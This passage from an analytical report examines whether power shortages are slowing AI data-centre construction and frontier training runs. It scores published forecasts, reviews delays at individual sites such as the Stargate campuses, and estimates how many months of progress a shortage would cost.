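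The claim that demand is ten times supply is therefore wrong. The predicted halt isn't due until 2030, and TechRadar made it conditional on nobody bringing new power sources online. Companies are already bringing new sources online, so the condition will probably never be met and the prediction can't really be proven wrong.

### Epoch AI's opposite forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI predicted that power bottlenecks would add "months — but not years" to construction times and wouldn't substantially slow AI scaling in the US. It thought the country would quite likely have enough power until 2030. The forecast about construction times is easier to test than most of the warnings because it predicts how long the delay will be, but Epoch AI didn't say whether it meant the average site or every site.

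Lisay reports Howden's finding that power constraints can extend construction by up to 72 months. The longest delay could be six years while the average is six months, so Howden's finding and Epoch AI's forecast could both be right. If Epoch AI meant every site, its forecast has already failed, because a Stargate site in New Mexico is running about two years late for lack of a power supply. If it meant the average delay, weighted by capacity, the forecast looks good so far, but the hardest years are still to come.

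| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, early 2024 | Not enough electricity to run all the chips | 2025 | Borne out literally; refuted as a limit on growth |
| Zuckerberg, April 2024 | Energy will run short before money does | None | Too vague |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest cluster needs 1 GW, then 10 GW, then 100 GW, with power the main constraint | 2026, 2028, 2030 | Size borne out for 2026; the rest not yet due |
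| Gartner, November 2024 | Power constrains 40% of existing AI data centres | 2027 | Not yet due, and probably too vague |
| Huang, November 2025 | China will win the AI race, partly through cheaper energy | None | Too vague |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Power adds months, not years | 2030 | Not yet due; holding on average but not at every site |
| Horton, October 2026 | AI will run out of power without much more investment | 2030s | Not yet due, and conditional |
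| TechRadar, November 2026 | Demand is already ten times supply | Now | Refuted |
| TechRadar, November 2026 | The AI boom could halt | 2030 | Not yet due, and conditional |

### Microsoft's idle chips and Santa Clara's empty buildings

The best-known evidence that power has already slowed AI comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In a podcast interview around the start of November 2025, he said the company was now short of "warm shells" (buildings with power and cooling ready for servers) rather than chips, and had chips in storage that it couldn't plug in.

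Nadella's statement deserves more weight than a forecast because he was describing his own company and admitting that expensive equipment was losing value while unused. But investors were worried at the time that companies were buying too many chips, and a shortage of power was a more reassuring explanation for idle chips than a shortage of customers. He also didn't say how many chips were idle, where, or for how long.

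A company can lack a warm shell because the grid connection is missing or because the building isn't finished. Microsoft probably caused some of the shortage of space it faced by autumn 2025. In March, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had given up about 2 GW of data centre projects in the US and Europe, apparently because it expected to have more capacity than it needed.

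Santa Clara, California, is a clearer case. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished data centres there, owned by Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure, could stand empty for years while the city's utility upgraded its grid. The upgrade was due in 2028. The buildings lacked only electricity, so nothing else could explain the delay. But together they would draw a little under 0.1 GW, less than 1% of US AI capacity at the time.

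### Half of the data centres planned for 2026

In spring 2026, many outlets reported that half of the US data centre capacity planned for that year would be delayed or cancelled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced the claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Bloomberg used data from Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in the US in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction, leaving 7 GW, or 58% of the total, not under construction.

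The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's headlines as saying that up to half of the data centres "might be delayed or canceled". Knuhtsen and colleagues report that within days TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and The Register ran stories saying half had been cancelled. Sightline's figures don't support that, because a project that nobody has started building may only be delayed.

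Sightline was probably right that most of the 7 GW would miss 2026. Even a very fast developer needs at least eight months to build a large data centre, so a site not under construction in April had little chance of opening by December. But Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that many of those projects were never serious. One developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. In June 2025, while still looking for customers, APR Energy announced a 400 MW site that was to open in early 2026.

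They also argue that Sightline's list omits much of what companies are building. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the US, not counting what other developers are building for them. SemiAnalysis, where the three work, expects 21 GW of additions in 2026, so even Sightline's full 12 GW would cover only a little over half of that. Sightline seems to track large, publicly announced projects, which are more likely to be delayed than another building on a cloud company's existing campus.

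The reply also has weaknesses. Knuhtsen and colleagues stress that over six months their forecast for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own sites and less than 5% for leased ones. Such small revisions don't show that the forecast was accurate, and a forecast that already allows for delays won't move when they happen. SemiAnalysis also sells a dataset that competes with Sightline's. Its staff do think power is short, but they think experienced developers find ways around the shortage. The same article gives waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in several cities, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect spare grid capacity to run out by 2027.

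Both sides can be scored in early 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right, S&P Global's count of grid power for data centres should rise by clearly more in 2026 than in 2025, when it rose by 13 GW. A much smaller rise would suggest that the delays reached serious projects too. Arshad quotes a newer prediction from Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who expects 50% to 60% of projects to take longer than the one to two years developers are counting on. Her prediction differs from the earlier claim because it concerns developers' timetables in general and has no end date.

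### What delays individual data centres

The individual cases show how often a "power delay" turns out to be something else:

| Project | Delay | Main causes | Did it lack electricity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | First 50 MW took 10–11 months instead of 4 | Late equipment; slow installation of cooling and electrical systems | Not for this phase |
| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | Missed 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Permits, weather, redesign for new Nvidia systems, possibly a transformer explosion | Mostly no |
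| Two sites in Santa Clara, California | Possibly years | Upgrade to the city's grid | Yes |
| Stargate, New Mexico | About two years | Air permits, a gas pipeline and local opposition | Yes, but mainly for lack of permission |

The Nebius and Core Scientific cases come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, who blame inexperienced builders' optimistic timetables. Ten months is still very fast for a data centre. But Nebius's later phases do depend on power. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for 400 MW of gas engines at the site.

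### Stargate's promises and progress

Stargate is a useful test because OpenAI and its partners announced it early, with unusually large targets. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counts 0.3 GW operating in April 2026. That was only about 3% of the total projected by 2029, but most of the capacity isn't due until the end of 2028.

A fairer comparison counts only the capacity due by April. The developer Crusoe is constructing eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, and planned to finish the third and fourth in March 2026. Four buildings would have provided about 0.6 GW, so Stargate had half the capacity planned for April. Epoch AI first reported that 0.6 GW was running, but corrected this when a statement from Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied a much lower figure. Epoch then expected the site to reach 0.6 GW in late May, but Cleanview reports that the third and fourth buildings still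 weren't online in June.

| Site | Planned | Latest progress | Power source | Known obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.3 GW in April 2026; next two buildings late in June | On-site gas and grid | Power and cooling faults |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Construction well under way in October | On-site gas | Two-month pause in state permits |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September | On-site fuel cells | Permits, pipeline, opposition |
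| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | First building framed in March, due by October | Mostly its own generation and storage | None reported |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | First two buildings about half roofed | Mostly solar, wind and batteries | None reported |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations in spring | Grid | Local opposition |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared | Probably grid | Local ban on future data centres |

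Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* puts the site's operating power at zero. OpenAI had said that the Milam County and Lordstown sites could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. Epoch AI expects the Milam County site to be finished only at the end of 2028, and found no large data centre under construction in Lordstown.

A shortage of power seems unlikely to have caused the delays at Abilene. Texas approved the site's first gas plant six days after Crusoe applied, and the site also has a grid connection. The Information reported that problems with power and cooling equipment took the data centre offline for days at a time during its first winter. Those are faults in a new and complicated system, and more power plants elsewhere wouldn't have prevented them. Cleanview doesn't give a cause for the late buildings.

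The campus in Shackelford County had a permit for only 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what it needs, until Texas approved 2,582 MW on 19 November, as Thomas reported in *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). The approval was well timed for OpenAI because the state's governor-elect had promised during her campaign to pause all data centre permits.

New Mexico is the one site where the lack of a power supply has clearly caused a long delay. It was publicly scheduled to be operating in late 2026. The site chose on-site power to avoid waiting for the grid, but its gas pipeline has been delayed. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and that federal officials then demanded a full review because the project lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for first power to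 2029. SemiAnalysis has since become more optimistic, with Holbrook and colleagues expecting full power in mid-2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 5.1 million H100-equivalents there at the end of 2028.

In August, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). If the campus is separate from the seven sites, the planned total has roughly doubled since Epoch AI counted 0.3 GW in operation.

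### The missing comparison

To measure how much limited electricity has held back AI, we would have to compare the computing capacity companies have today with what they would have if electricity were immediately available everywhere. Nobody can observe the second quantity, but both sides tend to argue as if they had.

People who dismiss the warnings point out that AI computing has kept growing quickly. It has, but it might have grown faster. The number of chips waiting for power depends on how many arrive and how long each one waits:

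idle capacity = capacity delivered per year × average wait in years

Suppose half of the AI chips added worldwide in 2025, about 7.5 GW, reached the US. If each chip waited three months for power, about 1.9 GW would sit idle at any time, or around a tenth of all US AI capacity. This wouldn't show up in the usual growth figures, because Epoch AI counts chips when manufacturers sell them. Nadella's statement is consistent with a wait of three weeks for a few chips or a year for many.

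Companies also pay to avoid waiting for power, and that expense has reduced growth without stopping it. Crusoe's chief executive puts the cost of its data centres, including gas plants but not chips, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, while Cleanview gives $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without its own power. The extra $9 billion or so can't all be for power, because an off-grid plant costs only about $5 billion per gigawatt. But even that $5 billion means a fixed budget buys about 12% less computing, if a complete data centre normally costs $37 billion per gigawatt.

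People who believe the warnings are wrong to count every late site as lost computing. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene in March 2026, but Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site and OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere. A delay reduces total computing only when no other site has room for the chips meant for the late building, so it may have no effect while chips are scarce.

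The closest available comparison is between Stargate's Abilene site and the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Construction began at around the same time. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, the Indiana site passed 1 GW in March 2026 using only grid power, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. This suggests that a good grid connection can still be faster than a private power plant, but it's unclear how much of the difference came from electricity, because the sites also had different builders, chips and utilities.

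Better evidence would come from the companies' own records of when each batch of chips arrived, when it first ran, and what caused any delay. Microsoft must have these records for the chips Nadella described, and publishing them would help answer the question more than another forecast would.

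## Working out what power does to frontier training dates

A power shortage that holds back AI data centres in general won't necessarily delay the next frontier model. The largest training run uses only a small part of a country's AI computing, but it needs that part in one place, or in a few places with very fast links between them.

### Why one run needs so much power in one place

Developers train a model on one large batch of data at a time. Each group of chips processes part of the batch and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The groups then combine these adjustments, called gradients, and they all need the updated model before they can start the next batch. A large run repeats this every few seconds for months. If the link between two groups is slow, both wait at every step.

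National totals can therefore make a frontier run look more or less feasible than it is. The US had 15 to 22 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, but its largest site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, had only about 0.75 GW. The country could add tens of gigawatts at scattered sites without gaining one large enough for the next frontier run. A country can also be short of power overall and still host a frontier run. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of the UK's, but both countries could still build a few gigawatt-scale sites.

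Large sites also face local limits. John Ketchum, who runs the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some places could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work", according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* The largest US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

### How much power one run will need

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would draw 1 to 2 GW each by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They used a version of the efficiency identity that also includes the length of the run:

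growth in power = growth in training computing ÷ (growth in run length × growth in computing per watt)

Run length matters because a longer run spreads the same calculations over more days and needs fewer chips at once.

| Input | Yearly growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) | Trend since 2018 |
| Computing per watt | 1.33–1.52 times | Past chip trends; the high figure adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers |
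| Run length | 1.1–1.2 times | Slower than the past 1.26–1.5, because many runs already last about 100 days |

The middle values of these ranges give 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42), or about 2.6 times a year. EPRI also drew many random combinations of the inputs, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

EPRI describes the starting point as around 100 MW in early 2025. The published range fits better with 80 MW, the level its trend line had reached by then:

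| Start of year | Growth of 2.2 times | Growth of 2.6 times | Growth of 2.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.08 GW | 0.08 GW | 0.08 GW |
| 2028 | 0.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 2.0 GW |
| 2030 | 4.1 GW | 9.5 GW | 16.4 GW |

The largest run at that time, for xAI's Grok 3, had used about 150 MW. Starting from that figure would raise the 2030 range to 8–31 GW.

The bottom of the published range is more believable than the top. Power per run had been growing 2.2-fold a year, and EPRI projects faster growth mainly because it assumes that run lengths will grow more slowly while computing keeps growing at the same pace. EPRI accepts that developers might let computing grow more slowly instead. Cost is another reason for doubt, since a 16 GW cluster would cost nearly $500 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt.

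Longer runs would lower the power forecast. If run lengths kept growing by 26% a year instead of 15%, runs would last about 320 days by 2030 instead of 200, and the middle forecast would fall from 9.5 to 6 GW. EPRI cites an estimate that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach a year around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036.

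A lab that is short of power can compensate by training for longer. With half the power it planned for, it could train for 200 days instead of 100 and finish about three months late. This gets harder as runs get longer, because a run that already takes nine months can't double in length.

A shift towards reinforcement learning would reduce the power needed at any one site but leave the total unchanged. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and developers adjust the model to favour what scored well. Making the attempts is inference, so it can be spread across many sites without exchanging gradients at every step. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a 10 GW run would go to such attempts and to generating training data.

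More inference for users would have a similar effect and could leave a smaller share of computing for training. EPRI thinks it is too early to predict a large shift. A company that spends heavily on inference also has more to gain from training a better or cheaper model, so spending on both tends to rise. OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 was $3 billion on training and $2 billion on inference.

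### The largest sites now and through 2028

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the power of each site's computing equipment, without cooling and losses. The table shows the three largest sites in November 2026 and the five with the largest planned sizes:

| Site | November 2026 | Planned | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
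| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | – | – |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | – | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | – | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | – | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

With cooling and losses, the three largest sites each have roughly 1.2 to 1.3 GW of facility power. EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest training run in November 2026 would need only 0.3 to 0.6 GW, so one site can already supply at least twice that. (Developers disclose too little about recent runs for outsiders to check how much power they actually used.)

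A site's power may not all go to one training run, though. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as SpaceX's own AI division. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them.

The single-site records that Epoch AI tracks double every seven months for computing and every ten for power. In yearly terms:

- Computing: 2^(12/7) = 3.3 times a year
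- Power: 2^(12/10) = 2.3 times a year
- Computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.43 times a year

This agrees with the 40% a year found for chips, partly because Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips they probably contain. The two Colossus sites are a better check because xAI disclosed its chips. Colossus 1 used about 1.4 kW per H100-equivalent in February 2025 and Colossus 2 used about 0.86 kW in mid-2026, which is also an improvement of a little over 40% a year.

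Both records have been growing faster than the longer trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, and EPRI calculates from the same data that their power grew 1.95 times a year. But the newer power trend is based on only six records, and New Carlisle set two of those by breaking its own previous record.

Data centers are built quickly compared with power plants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was a projection for Colossus 2, which took about 16 months. New Carlisle reached 1 GW two months late, and Abilene, due in July, had passed it by November. These delays are small, and some may not be real, because Epoch AI infers many dates from satellite images. For example, it assumes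 that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing.

The planned sites suggest that power will grow more slowly after early 2027. The three that would set power records in 2028 would have about half the power that the trend predicts, and a line fitted to the planned sites grows by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2.3. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five projected records. The evidence also doesn't show that a lack of electricity is the cause.

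Growth in computing capacity may slow less than growth in power. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to trend around the start of 2028. By then, Meta's Hyperion would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, about 30% below the trend line but within its margin of error. Hyperion would use about 0.45 kW per H100-equivalent, roughly half the figure for Colossus 2.

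Some of these sites will probably be smaller than planned. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. Epoch AI lists only sites already under construction, so the first reduction is too large for its list, but the second may apply. Even at half its planned size, Fairwater would have around 1.5 GW of facility power, enough for the run that EPRI forecasts for 2028. No site on the list would reach EPRI's minimum of 4 GW for 2030, though developers still have time to expand one.

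### Taking a larger share of existing computing

A lab can grow without waiting for new power by taking over computing capacity that is already running. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Older or scattered chips like these may not suit a frontier training run, but a lab can use them to serve customers and free its best site for training.

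Even after tripling its capacity to 1.9 GW in 2025, OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing. Much of the computing outside the leading developers probably served smaller developers or other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems.

A lab can also devote a larger share of its computing to its largest run. On EPRI's path, the largest run at the end of 2025 needed about 0.2 GW, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in a lab's total computing to lengthen lead times by about a year, but notes that longer lead times limit that total more directly than the size of any one run.

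This room to grow will eventually run out. Epoch AI illustrates how soon by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five, or around 2031. A power shortage could bring that date closer by slowing the world's total while the leading labs kept buying:

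| Yearly growth in the world's AI computing | Time for the two labs to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.9 years |
| 2 times | 2 years |

In the last case, the shortage would barely affect the leading labs for two years. After that, their growth would have to fall to the industry's rate almost at once.

### Splitting one run between sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer can link several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this distributed training when one organisation coordinates distant sites, as distinct from training shared among many parties. Distributed training needs dedicated cables. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over home internet connections would take 5,000 years if the computers simply exchanged full gradients.

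Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI has designed a much larger run, which would use 10 GW across 23 sites in the eastern US. Each site is near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable would link them. The run would take about 100 days and use 100 times as much computing as Grok 4.

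Every site keeps a copy of the model and processes its share of each batch, so the sites mainly have to exchange gradients. They have very little time to do it:

- The run processes 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million batches. Finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each.
- Exchanging gradients can take only about 0.25 seconds if it is to lengthen the run by no more than 5%.
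- A signal takes 0.024 seconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre.
- The model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, their gradients come to about 1.2 million gigabits, which a link carrying 6 million gigabits per second can send in 0.19 seconds.

The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, but Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost only $410 million. The servers would cost around $150 billion.

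The batch size is the least certain part of the design. Beyond a certain size, larger batches do little to help a model learn. Epoch AI extrapolates from published research to get a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, but DeepSeek used at most 63 million for V3. A batch of 63 million tokens would take only 0.27 seconds to process. Exchanging gradients would take almost as long, so the run could last up to 80% longer. Faster links would reduce the delay, but even with perfect links, the distance would add about 9% to the length of the run.

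The power supply is also uncertain because the design relies on much the same spare capacity as flexible load, so data centres would have to cut back when demand peaks. The other sites would then have to take over the missing share of each batch or wait. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could offer so much power. Linking sites also lets a single run use scattered power but doesn't increase the national total.

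Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites, which are simpler to run, and to link smaller ones mainly for runs above 10 GW. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that 1 to 5 GW would likely be possible on one campus by 2030, and 2 to 45 GW across a network. On that estimate, most of EPRI's range for 2030 would require linked sites.

### How many months a shortage would cost

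A delay in hardware delays AI progress by less, because developers also find algorithms that need less computing. According to EPRI, for example, DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 MW of power and a tenth of the computing Meta had used for a model that V3 matched or beat.

Suppose that computing grows 3.3 times a year, like the single-site record, and that algorithms improve 3 times a year. Multiplying them gives combined progress of 9.9 times a year. If all new hardware then arrives a year late, developers have 3.3 times less computing than planned on any given date. The time that combined progress takes to make up that factor is:

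log(3.3) ÷ log(9.9) = 0.52 years

A one-year delay in hardware therefore sets combined progress back by about six months. This estimate doesn't depend much on how fast algorithms improve. The setback would be just under eight months if they improved twofold a year and just under six if they improved 3.5-fold.

Now suppose that power at the largest site grows 1.5 times a year instead of 2.3 for three years, as the planned sites suggest it might. Power, and therefore computing, ends up lower by this factor:

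(2.3 ÷ 1.5)³ = 3.6

The loss is about 13 months of hardware growth at the normal rate of 3.3 times a year, or nearly seven months of combined progress. This estimate assumes that growth returns to normal after three years. If growth stays slow, the largest site will reach its planned computing capacity about 20 months late, and combined progress will be about eight months late.

The main assumption in both calculations is that algorithmic progress won't slow when hardware progress does. It might, because researchers need computing to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on the computing available for experiments. In this model, halving the growth in computing also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The shortages above would then eventually set combined progress back by about a year,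 rather than six or seven months. The model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up research enough to keep progress going without more computing.

The better assumption depends on the kind of shortage. If only the largest sites lack power, researchers can run experiments elsewhere, and algorithmic progress need not slow. A national shortage would probably affect experiments too.

The same method gives a rough answer for the two test cases. It uses the lowest supply estimate, 59 GW by the end of 2030, and assumes that the largest run shrinks in proportion to the total:

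| | 100 GW needed | 250 GW needed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing planned for, relative to what the power supports | 1.7 times | 4.2 times |
| Planned growth in computing | 2 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
| Hardware behind by | 9 months | 20 months |
| Combined progress behind by, if algorithms don't slow | 4 months | 9 months |

If algorithms slowed in proportion to hardware, combined progress would fall behind by the full 9 or 20 months. At the highest supply estimate, 245 GW, there would be no delay in the lower case and a negligible delay in the higher case.

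These delays also assume that better algorithms can fully replace missing computing power, which may not hold if some methods work only at large scale. The delays are probably too long for the leading labs, which would supply their largest training run first. A run of 9.5 GW, the middle of EPRI's forecast for 2030, would use only 16% of the 59 GW. But the delays could be too short if that power is scattered across the country and training over long distances works less well than Epoch AI expects.
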